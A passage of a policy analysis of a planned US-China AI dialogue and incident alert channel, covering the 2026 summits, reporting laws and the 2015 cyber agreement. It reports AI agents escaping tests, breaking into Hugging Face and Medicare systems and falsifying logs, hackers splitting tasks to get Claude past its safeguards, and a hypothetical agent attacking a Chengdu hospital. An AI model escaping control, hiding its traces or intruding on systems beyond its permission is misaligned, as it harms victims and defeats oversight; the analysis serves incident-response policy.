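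China published its account the same day. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions, the AI dialogue or the incident channel, and it attributes the sentence on AI to Xi alone. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, interpreted the account more generously, as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg wrote.

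The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. If he is right, the understanding goes much further than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell how much further the agreement goes, because Bessent described it in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later he spoke of launching a "major military operation". "Any military decisions" seems to rule out a ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself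 because a sailor would be too slow, while "major" probably allows it. A military AI agent that breaks into a foreign power grid and waits there is even harder to classify, because its owner might call that spying.

Bessent also did not explain what being involved means, and the Lima wording had the same gap. Without a definition, an officer who only switched the system on earlier that day could claim to be involved.

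Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with all of these versions but confirms none of them. He might have agreed to everything Bessent described but preferred not to publish it, perhaps to avoid questions about China's own weapons. Or Bessent might have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific commitment. The September disagreement over "super intelligence" makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

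No joint text on the military understanding appears to exist. The Chinese account of the meeting leaves it out, and the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried rests on a television interview with Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. After Lima, by contrast, both governments included the sentence on nuclear weapons in their summaries, so each could later quote the other's words. Beijing can't use a television interview that way, and Washington can't hold Beijing to a promise that only Bessent has described.

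The leaders could put commitments in writing when they wanted to. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Global Times (2026) summary of the declaration did not mention AI.

Trump added a third account on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because "it may be too super". He had previously argued that rules would slow American companies and help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump may have meant the understanding that Bessent described, the September channel, or something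 new. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological lead.

### Has the dialogue met, and is the channel open?

Neither government appears to have announced a session of the AI dialogue by 22 November, although they did announce other meetings. The Board of Trade, which the two presidents agreed in May to create, held its first session by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced this within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The lack of an announcement about AI suggests that officials had not held a separate session by then, though they may have met privately or in the last week of the month.

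It seems generous to count the Shenzhen summit itself as the exchange the two governments had promised, though they could argue that it was. Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, and Xi did talk about AI there. But The Straits Times put the meeting at about an hour, and the leaders also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss. A few minutes on AI would be enough for the presidents to set a direction, but not to compare how their countries test models or to decide what counts as an incident.

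The channel doesn't appear to be open either. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of setting it up in the future, and no opening seems to have been announced since. Neither government has named the office that will run it. Bessent negotiated the channel, but Treasury officials won't necessarily be the ones who answer the calls. Triolo suggested to VOA that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. He also thought that a channel's survival would depend on how well the two governments protect the sensitive information that passes through it. If the Chengdu hospital lost its records tomorrow, Beijing would presumably have to use its embassy in Washington or He's contacts with Bessent.

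### What Miami might add

The G20 summit in Miami in mid-December would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year. Reuters (via AsiaOne) expected it to cover the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government appears to have promised a result on AI.

Stan reported that Washington has asked the G20 to leave AI alone, so the group as a whole is unlikely to make progress on it. Any progress would have to come from the two leaders' own meeting. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could include AI, and Trump could explain his guardrails in Miami. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two governments might prefer to show results on farm trade first, because it is easier than AI or chips and would build trust.

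Even a small step on AI would be useful. The two governments could each name one contact office and set a date for the first session of the dialogue. They could also publish the same sentence about humans in military decisions, which would be easy if they have agreed on it.

The table shows the position in late November 2026.

| Subject | What both governments have published | What only one side has announced | What neither has specified |
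|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | They will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by" (US) or "in" (China) November | Bessent expects an exchange of practices for testing models before release | Whether Shenzhen counted as the November exchange, and when officials will next meet |
| Incident channel | They will establish one | Bessent: for prompt alerts about serious incidents | Opening date, responsible offices, definition of an incident, any duty to warn or reply |
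| Malicious users of AI | Nothing specific | Bessent in May: keep powerful models from non-state actors. Xi in September: guard together against malicious use | Whether police and cyber-defence officers may use the channel |
| AI in military decisions | Nothing in 2026. The 2024 statement covers the use of nuclear weapons | Bessent: humans must take part. Xi, more generally: AI must stay under human control | Which decisions count, what taking part means, how anyone would check |
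| "Joint guardrails" | Nothing | Trump: he and Xi will set some up | Content, timetable and form |
| Name of the technology | Each text uses its own term | White House: both leaders will use "super intelligence" | Whether Beijing will ever use the term itself |

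## What could they tell each other about malicious users of AI?

American and Chinese officials could exchange anything from the address of a rented server to the name of the hacker who rented it. Both governments fear criminals and terrorists who use AI, so sharing this information is the easiest of the channel's three functions to agree on. But companies hold much of the useful information, and some of the most capable hackers work for one of the two governments.

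### Shared fears

A government can help to catch a criminal without slowing its own AI companies or disclosing what its army is building.

Officials on both sides have spoken of malicious users as a joint concern. Bessent named non-state actors as a worry in May, and in September he said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Xi made his own proposal on malicious use days later. Chinese scholars have described more specific threats. In the essays by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao lists terrorist organisations among the groups that AI could strengthen, and Xiao worries that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

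Bessent thinks Beijing has become more worried about its own companies' products. "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are," he told Axios, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. But this is an American's account of what Chinese officials think.

Recent cases give both governments reason to worry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described more ambitious criminals. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another break-in, attackers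 started with a single stolen access token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The evidence on biology is thinner. Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station WDBO. A blocked request doesn't show whether the person could have made anything in a laboratory. Anthropic also sees only its own users and chose its cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show how common such misuse is.

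The two governments may disagree about who counts as malicious. China's spy chief has warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability, The News International reported, so Beijing might ask for help against an exile who writes pamphlets with a chatbot, which Washington should refuse. Anthropic's 2026 report counts systems that identify and monitor dissidents as misuse, but a government that runs such a system would be unlikely to agree. The negotiators would probably do better to list specific crimes, such as attacks on hospitals, than to rely on the word "malicious".

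### What there is to share, and who has it

The hospital's engineers in Chengdu have technical traces of the attack, such as addresses and code samples, and security companies and the data centre may have more. An American hospital that received the traces could block the addresses and search its own network for the same code. Sharing the traces does China little harm, although they show what its engineers noticed and, by omission, what they missed. An intruder who obtained them would know which tools to replace.

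Traces of an attack also go out of date faster than they used to. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group, linked by the company to Russian espionage, that had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. If a ministry takes a week to approve sharing a code sample, the sample may no longer match any malware in use when it arrives. A description of the attacker's habits, such as which systems it enters first, would probably stay useful for longer.

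A suspect's name is more useful than an address but harder to share. Police or intelligence agencies may have identified the person, or an AI company may have a customer's payment details. Given the name, the other country's police could question the suspect, seize equipment or freeze bank accounts. But sharing it may reveal how the sender learned it, perhaps from an informant or an intercepted call. When the two countries made a cyber agreement in 2015, the law firm Akin Gump warned in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* that Washington might not always want to document its proof of Chinese hacking, because doing so could compromise sensitive intelligence.

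Careless suspects sometimes expose evidence that a government could pass on without endangering any informant. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, exposed the address of their own server and several of the credentials for their tools. An account name can mislead investigators, though, because the account may belong to a victim. Attackers in the same collective stole a customer's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

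Information about a software flaw is probably the most dangerous kind to share. The country that receives it can repair its own systems, but it can also attack anyone who hasn't repaired theirs. Both countries run much of the same software, so the sender may be exposing a weakness in its own systems, including those in hospitals. The flaw may be known to the software's developer, an outside researcher, an AI company whose model found it, or an intelligence agency that was saving it for its own use.

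It would be safer to report a flaw to the developer first and to the other government once a repair exists. The later warning would still help, because many attackers rely on old flaws. Artex, an AI hacking tool that spread in the autumn of 2026, floods its targets with attempts to exploit known, unrepaired flaws, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. A list of the flaws that attackers are using this week would be worth sending even if all of them were already public.

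If someone steals a closed model, its developer is the most likely to know. A warning would let the other government look for copies on servers in its territory and test what the model can do. But it would also reveal a security failure and the fact that a valuable model is outside its developer's control, which might interest the receiving country's own companies. Developers are already wary of disclosing much about their security. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that it limits what it shares about its security controls to avoid helping attackers, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

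Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the downloaded copies can't be recalled. Hackers can also modify freely available tools to remove restrictions on malicious use, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. Asianet Newsable's *US And China Reportedly Prepare For High-Stakes AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has few safeguards against hacking.

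Artex shows how quickly a free tool can spread, although it is a framework for running attacks rather than a model. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations improve their defences. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI thought the true number was higher, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Taking down the original would not affect those panels. But a warning after the release can still describe what an altered copy does and which sites distribute it, so that hospitals can prepare.

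Suspicious requests to an AI model are visible mainly to the company that runs it. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and summarised the activity it had observed from each. Records like these can show an attack before it reaches a victim. They matter most for biology, where a worrying series of questions may be the only warning anyone gets. Someone banned by an American company can turn to a Chinese model, so a description of the questions they asked would help the Chinese company recognise similar ones. But anyone who obtained the description would also learn which questions to avoid. The records also contain customers' private conversations, including those of people who turn out to be innocent.

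### Could the laboratories police themselves?

Companies hold much of this information, so they could exchange it directly. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had floated a proposal to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, in The Indian Express, bases this claim on one anonymous source. Asianet Newsable reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue, had sounded out Chinese officials on the idea. The texts the two governments published later that month did not include the proposal.

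The advantage of direct contact between laboratories is speed. A laboratory in San Francisco that bans a hacker could send the pattern of the hacker's requests to laboratories in Hangzhou and Beijing, whose engineers could search their own records the same day. A message sent through the two governments might take weeks.

But the laboratories distrust each other, mainly because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to help create K3. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats illicit distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and biological research, and accuses laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of it. Anthropic would therefore be explaining how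 it detects misuse to companies it accuses of misuse. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told the news site Semafor in May that he would be wary of AI talks with China because they would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

Beijing's apparent conditions would make the exchange even harder. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a signal of what China wanted. In it, CCTV asked why the United States should not first investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish the rules of their "identification mechanisms" and submit them to outside audits. If those mechanisms include the ones that catch hackers, publishing the rules in detail would also help hackers avoid them.

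The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes the post, called self-policing insufficient after runaway AI agents carried out break-ins that summer. The criticism seems fair for runaway agents, since a laboratory would have to report its own failures. It is less persuasive for criminal users, because a laboratory has its own good reasons to remove them.

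Some sharing already happens in public. Anthropic says it hopes its misuse reports will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms, and developers in China can read them too. Private messages would be faster and could include details too sensitive to publish, but those are the details a laboratory would least like to give a competitor. Warnings about biological misuse might be an exception, because companies in either country would gain little from knowing how a rival detects it, and both countries would suffer from an epidemic.

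### When the hackers work for a government

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into other organisations' computers. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Mint, as many as four of the attempts succeeded.

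The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the next step. Claude's reports sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

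Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations when it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the attribution to China "unfounded speculation" and told the United States to stop using cybersecurity to smear China, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution at that point. According to Mint, Anthropic said it was confident because of the digital infrastructure the hackers used and other clues, but its public account of the campaign does not describe those clues.

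An incident channel would probably not have helped. If Washington had sent Beijing the account details and asked it to arrest the hackers, Beijing's easiest reply would have been a denial, whether or not Anthropic was right. If Anthropic was right, the Chinese state would have learned from the request which of its operations the Americans had discovered, and perhaps how. If Anthropic was wrong, Beijing would have needed the evidence to find the real culprits, and Washington might have withheld it to protect its sources.

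Washington would be in the same position if Beijing complained about American hackers. Each government counts the other's hackers as malicious actors but not its own. Gulf News reported that Trump played down Chinese espionage in a December 2026 Fox News interview by saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

The two governments could limit the channel to discussing criminals, but only if they could tell criminals from spies. Skill used to help distinguish them, because only states could afford large teams of good hackers. Anthropic's 2026 report found that it no longer does, because the methods of the 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, the same report described Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry". An American company attacked with a student's exploit could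 easily suspect the Chinese army.

On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using Artex against several government agencies. The targets included the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department, according to Gulf News. The public evidence is incomplete. The FBI did not mention these breaches or blame China for them in its November alert about Artex. Microsoft had found a China-aligned group using the tool against hundreds of organisations, but that doesn't prove the same group broke into the agencies.

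The Chinese embassy denied the accusation, The Straits Times reported, and in the same statement called for closer international cooperation on cybersecurity and new rules. Washington could test that offer by sending Beijing the addresses of Artex control panels on Chinese networks, without saying who it thinks broke into the FBI. Beijing could then shut down the panels that belong to criminals and quietly leave any of its own alone. That would not satisfy the FBI, but hospitals in both countries would face fewer attackers.

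### The cyber agreement of 2015

The closest precedent for sharing such information is the cyber agreement that President Barack Obama and Xi reached in September 2015. It required timely responses to requests for information and assistance concerning malicious cyber activities, according to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement* records that each government also promised to update the other on its investigations and to take action "as appropriate", a phrase that left each free to decide that no action was appropriate.

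At talks in Washington that December, ministers from the two governments agreed on guidelines for what a request for cybercrime assistance should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, according to iTnews' *US, China agree to guidelines for requesting cybercrime assistance*. They also planned a hotline. In *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, the EastWest Institute had expected calls to go to the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Justice, so the hotline would have connected the officials who handle cybercrime rather than the two leaders.

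Under those rules, Beijing could have sent a request about the Chengdu attack with the agreed details, and Washington would have owed it an answer. If the answer was late or useless, Beijing could have complained at the next ministerial meeting, where ministers were supposed to review how quickly and how well each side responded. The governments have published no such duty to answer requests for the 2026 channel.

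The list of participants was promising, but some of the Chinese officials who received complaints about hacking may have been colleagues of the hackers. According to the White House text in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies took part. China's participants included its police ministry and the Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign espionage.

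Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not forbid ordinary spying on each other's governments. By that standard, only part of the 2025 campaign would be forbidden. Stealing a chemical manufacturer's formula for a Chinese competitor would break the agreement, but reading a ministry's email would not.

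Analysts disagree about whether the promise reduced theft. Washington had threatened sanctions before the summit, and the Council on Foreign Relations asked in *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* whether the agreement was a breakthrough or a Chinese manoeuvre to avoid them. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought Xi's military reforms and American pressure had both contributed. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect.

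Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, co-chaired a second round of talks in June 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). A fall in theft is weak evidence that the duty to answer requests worked, because a government can reduce its own hacking without helping to investigate anyone else's. The obvious test would be how many requests each government received and answered, but neither appears to have published a count.

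The arrangement faded after Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced the talks with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and does not appear to have met again. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking companies in association with the Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein accused China of breaking its 2015 promise.

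Prosecutions had damaged cooperation before. The EastWest Institute noted that the 2015 dialogue replaced a working group that China had suspended after the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking. American prosecutors will presumably keep charging Chinese hackers, so any new arrangement on malicious users needs to survive an indictment. For example, police and cyber-defence staff could keep exchanging technical traces even when ministers have stopped meeting.

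Those staff could start from the 2015 guidelines, which would need only a few additions for AI. When sending a request, they could name the model the attacker used and say whether the attacker went through a company's account or ran a downloaded copy. They could also say whether the account may have been stolen and how confident they are about who was using it.

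## How would a warning about an AI incident work?

When a criminal attacks a hospital, the victim's government can ask other governments for help. After an accident, the government whose company caused it should ideally be the first to warn others, but it may not know what has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked another company. In September, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had opened health insurance files in June.

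### From Virginia to Chengdu

Suppose the agent in the Chengdu hospital escaped from an American developer's test. The developer's security staff have to notice the escape before they can warn anyone. Good monitoring might alert them within minutes, but they may see strange traffic on their own network without realising that it has reached a hospital. An agent can also falsify logs, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The hospital may notice first, but its engineers can't tell whose agent it is.

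The developer's executives and lawyers then decide whether to tell the US government. They may want several days to establish the facts before admitting that their company broke into a foreign hospital, especially if they expect a lawsuit. The law may not require them to report it. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* cited the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the two countries would use an alert system effectively.

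Once officials in Washington know about an event, they judge whether it is serious enough to pass the notification threshold. They need engineers who can read the developer's logs and someone with the authority to decide which details may go to China. A small team that does this regularly might need a few hours, but it could take days if every interested agency has to agree. The US government has little money for the technical work. CAISI, its testing centre, has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers.

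A contact point then sends the message. With a prepared form and somebody on duty in both capitals, this takes minutes. Without a night shift, the warning could go unread until morning, because three in the afternoon in Virginia is the middle of the night in Chengdu. The two contact points could find such gaps by sending each other routine test messages. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis, and test messages would be an easy way to start that habit.

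The official who takes the message in Beijing has to find the people who can act on it, and Lee and Hedlin describe Chinese oversight of AI as split among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. The hospital's engineers could probably search for a list of addresses within an hour or two. They might find nothing because the agent never arrived, or because the warning was too vague to guide a search. Beijing may also doubt Washington's explanation of the attack, but the hospital can disconnect its patient records before anyone resolves that doubt.

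Beijing's reply should say what the engineers found. This information would also help the developer, because the hospital might see that the agent is still active after the agent's operators believe they have stopped it.

If every stage goes well, the hospital could receive the warning on the day of the escape. The two governments can speed up the later stages by agreement, but most of the known delays in 2026 happened at the beginning, inside the company.

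### How serious must an incident be?

The experts who spoke to VOA differed on how serious an incident would have to be to prompt a warning. Triolo expected a break-in by an autonomous agent to be enough, while Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Sisson set no minimum, but wanted both leaders told quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command and control.

Officials could apply Triolo's test earlier than Chan's, because a developer can often establish from its own records that an agent entered someone else's system but usually can't see what happened afterwards. Officials waiting for proof of serious harm might still be waiting when ambulances were already turning away from the hospital. Chan's test would work better for warnings if it included harm that is likely but hasn't happened yet.

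Chan's test does have the advantage of producing fewer messages. Each message reveals something about an American or Chinese system, and officials who receive a harmless one every day will stop reading them carefully. The number of messages would hardly have been a problem in 2026. The publicly known break-ins include those at Hugging Face and the Australian portal, three by Anthropic's models and one at a German website. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, so a threshold that produces a few messages a year now might produce hundreds later.

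The governments could use both tests, each for a different audience. Technical staff would exchange short notices about any AI agent that breaks into a system in the other country, and ministers would hear about agents that caused or could cause serious harm. Sisson's nuclear cases would go straight to the leaders.

Bessent's threshold, a national security event, is probably easy to negotiate because each government can decide for itself what threatens national security. That discretion also makes it easy to evade. For example, officials in Washington could sincerely conclude that an outage at a hospital in Chengdu doesn't threaten US national security.

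### What must companies report at home?

Neither government can warn the other about incidents that its own companies keep to themselves. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October 2026 that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require it had stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, sets no reporting deadline. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report AI-related breaches to the government, but it is not a regulator and can't make companies use them.

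California was the first state to pass a law on the subject, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text published by CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

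The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes theft of a model's parameters, or loss of control of a model, if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. The only kind that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

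California's AI safety law missed the incidents that would have been most useful to report. The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The same Mission Local article found that the law also didn't cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, which the public learned about in September. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, asked how often models in development had "gone rogue" at companies that decided not to mention it, and said nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

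Even when a company files a report, it may not be shared widely. CalMatters (2025) reported that members of the public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and that companies may have trade secrets removed before legislators see them. The law allows the state to pass reports to the federal government but doesn't require it. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows that the state must give its legislature a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027.

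New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect the same day and has a shorter deadline, but its final version uses most of California's definitions. Illinois has also passed a law. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

China's deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are much shorter, but they cover organisations that run networks in China, including the victims of an attack. The rules were not written for an AI developer whose agent has caused trouble abroad. Lee and Hedlin note that the internet regulator has recently also demanded safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. These may prevent incidents, but they don't give the government a way to learn that one has happened.

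| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Cybersecurity incident reporting rules, in force since November 2025 |
| Who reports | The model's developer | The model's developer | Whoever runs the affected network |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators |
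| Main gap | Break-ins that injure nobody | Much the same | Harm that a Chinese developer's agent does abroad |

Beijing would probably hear about a serious attack on the Chengdu hospital within hours. Washington might hear from the developer two weeks later, or never if nobody was hurt. Under the laws in force in early December 2026, the first message through an incident channel is therefore more likely to be a question from the victim's government than a warning from the other side.

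A duty to report any break-in by an AI agent, whether or not it caused injury, would close much of the gap. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes it as asking for mandatory monitoring of models in training and testing, to catch conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information. The reports would still need to reach a federal office, because the federal government would run the channel to Beijing.

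### Two break-ins in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities, and took test answers from the company's production database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to stop the attack, two days after noticing it. Xiao, who identifies the model's developer as Z.ai, sees this as an example of why countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly.

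On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. It had told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the attack the same day, apparently unaware that it was the source. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of a related breach in its own systems to 19 July. The next day OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and access keys they had found. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

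The warning took much longer in the second case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later.

Now suppose that both victims had been Chinese, and that the incident channel had been open.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
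| 18 June | An agent opens the Medicare files | Nothing, unless OpenAI or the victim notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | From Beijing: times, addresses and a request to ask American developers about recent tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The same request, if Beijing has not already sent it |
| 19 July | OpenAI finds the related breach in its own systems | From Washington, if OpenAI has told it: a possible American source |
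| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | From Washington: the source, the purpose of the test and whether the agents have stopped |
| 28 July | OpenAI says that its agents also used accounts on four other services | From Washington: the names of any Chinese services among them |
| 10 September | Canberra learns about the Medicare files | From Washington: which files the agent opened, and when |

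No warning from Washington could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which was over before OpenAI knew about it. A question from Beijing might have been more useful, because few American companies test agents of this kind and an official could have asked each of them on 13 July whether it had run a hacking test that weekend. OpenAI might then have searched its records several days earlier. Beijing would have spent less time wondering whether the US government was behind the attack.

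A message on 20 July could also have helped other victims. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had used one of the four outside accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read the contents of the other two. The owners of those services may have had no reason to look for an intruder until somebody told them.

In the Medicare case, a better channel would have made little difference by itself, because Washington hadn't heard about the breach. The deadlines in California and New York start only when a company discovers or confirms an incident, so they wouldn't shorten a delay in noticing one. OpenAI wrote in its July update that it was finding accounts its models had used during other evaluations, and promised to notify the owners. If it had found the Medicare breach by then, it waited about six weeks to tell Canberra, and a 72-hour reporting rule covering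 such break-ins would have removed most of that delay. If it found the breach only in September, better monitoring would have helped more than any reporting rule.

### What should a notice contain?

The two governments could model a warning on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which both belong. Countries adopted it because the Soviet Union had kept quiet about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

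The convention applies when radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another country. The government responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The notice has to include, as far as the government knows them:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
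- the cause, established or assumed, and how the accident is likely to develop
- what has been released, how much, and how it is expected to behave
- weather and water conditions, and the results of environmental monitoring
- the protective measures that people outside the facility have taken or plan to take

Most of this applies fairly easily to AI incidents. In its notice about the Chengdu attack, Washington might say that an agent built on a named model left a test in Virginia at 14:10 and has reached at least two hospital networks in Sichuan. It would list the addresses the agent was using and say that the operators have closed the agent's accounts but can't yet confirm that it has stopped. It would advise hospitals to block the addresses and disconnect patient records. For the cause, Washington could write "unknown, probably a fault in the test environment". The convention allows a government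 to give an assumed cause, which is valuable here because waiting for certainty would make the warning too late. Washington would then have to send updates, which could correct the first guess.

The warning could leave out how the developer trained the model and how the agent escaped. A hospital doesn't need those details to protect itself, and Washington would more easily approve a warning without them.

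The convention also requires the sender to answer requests for further information promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, and each country to tell the others which office to contact. The published plans for the AI channel include neither requirement. The convention also lets governments decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, a provision that would be less helpful to copy. Both militaries would probably insist on similar freedom for their AI systems, which would make reporting voluntary for some of the most alarming incidents.

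A government may also have less reason to be honest about a stray AI agent than about a radiation leak. The Soviet Union couldn't hide Chernobyl for long because the fallout set off instruments in other countries. An agent's traffic may look much like other internet traffic, so a government could reasonably hope that nobody would trace it.

### When should a government send it?

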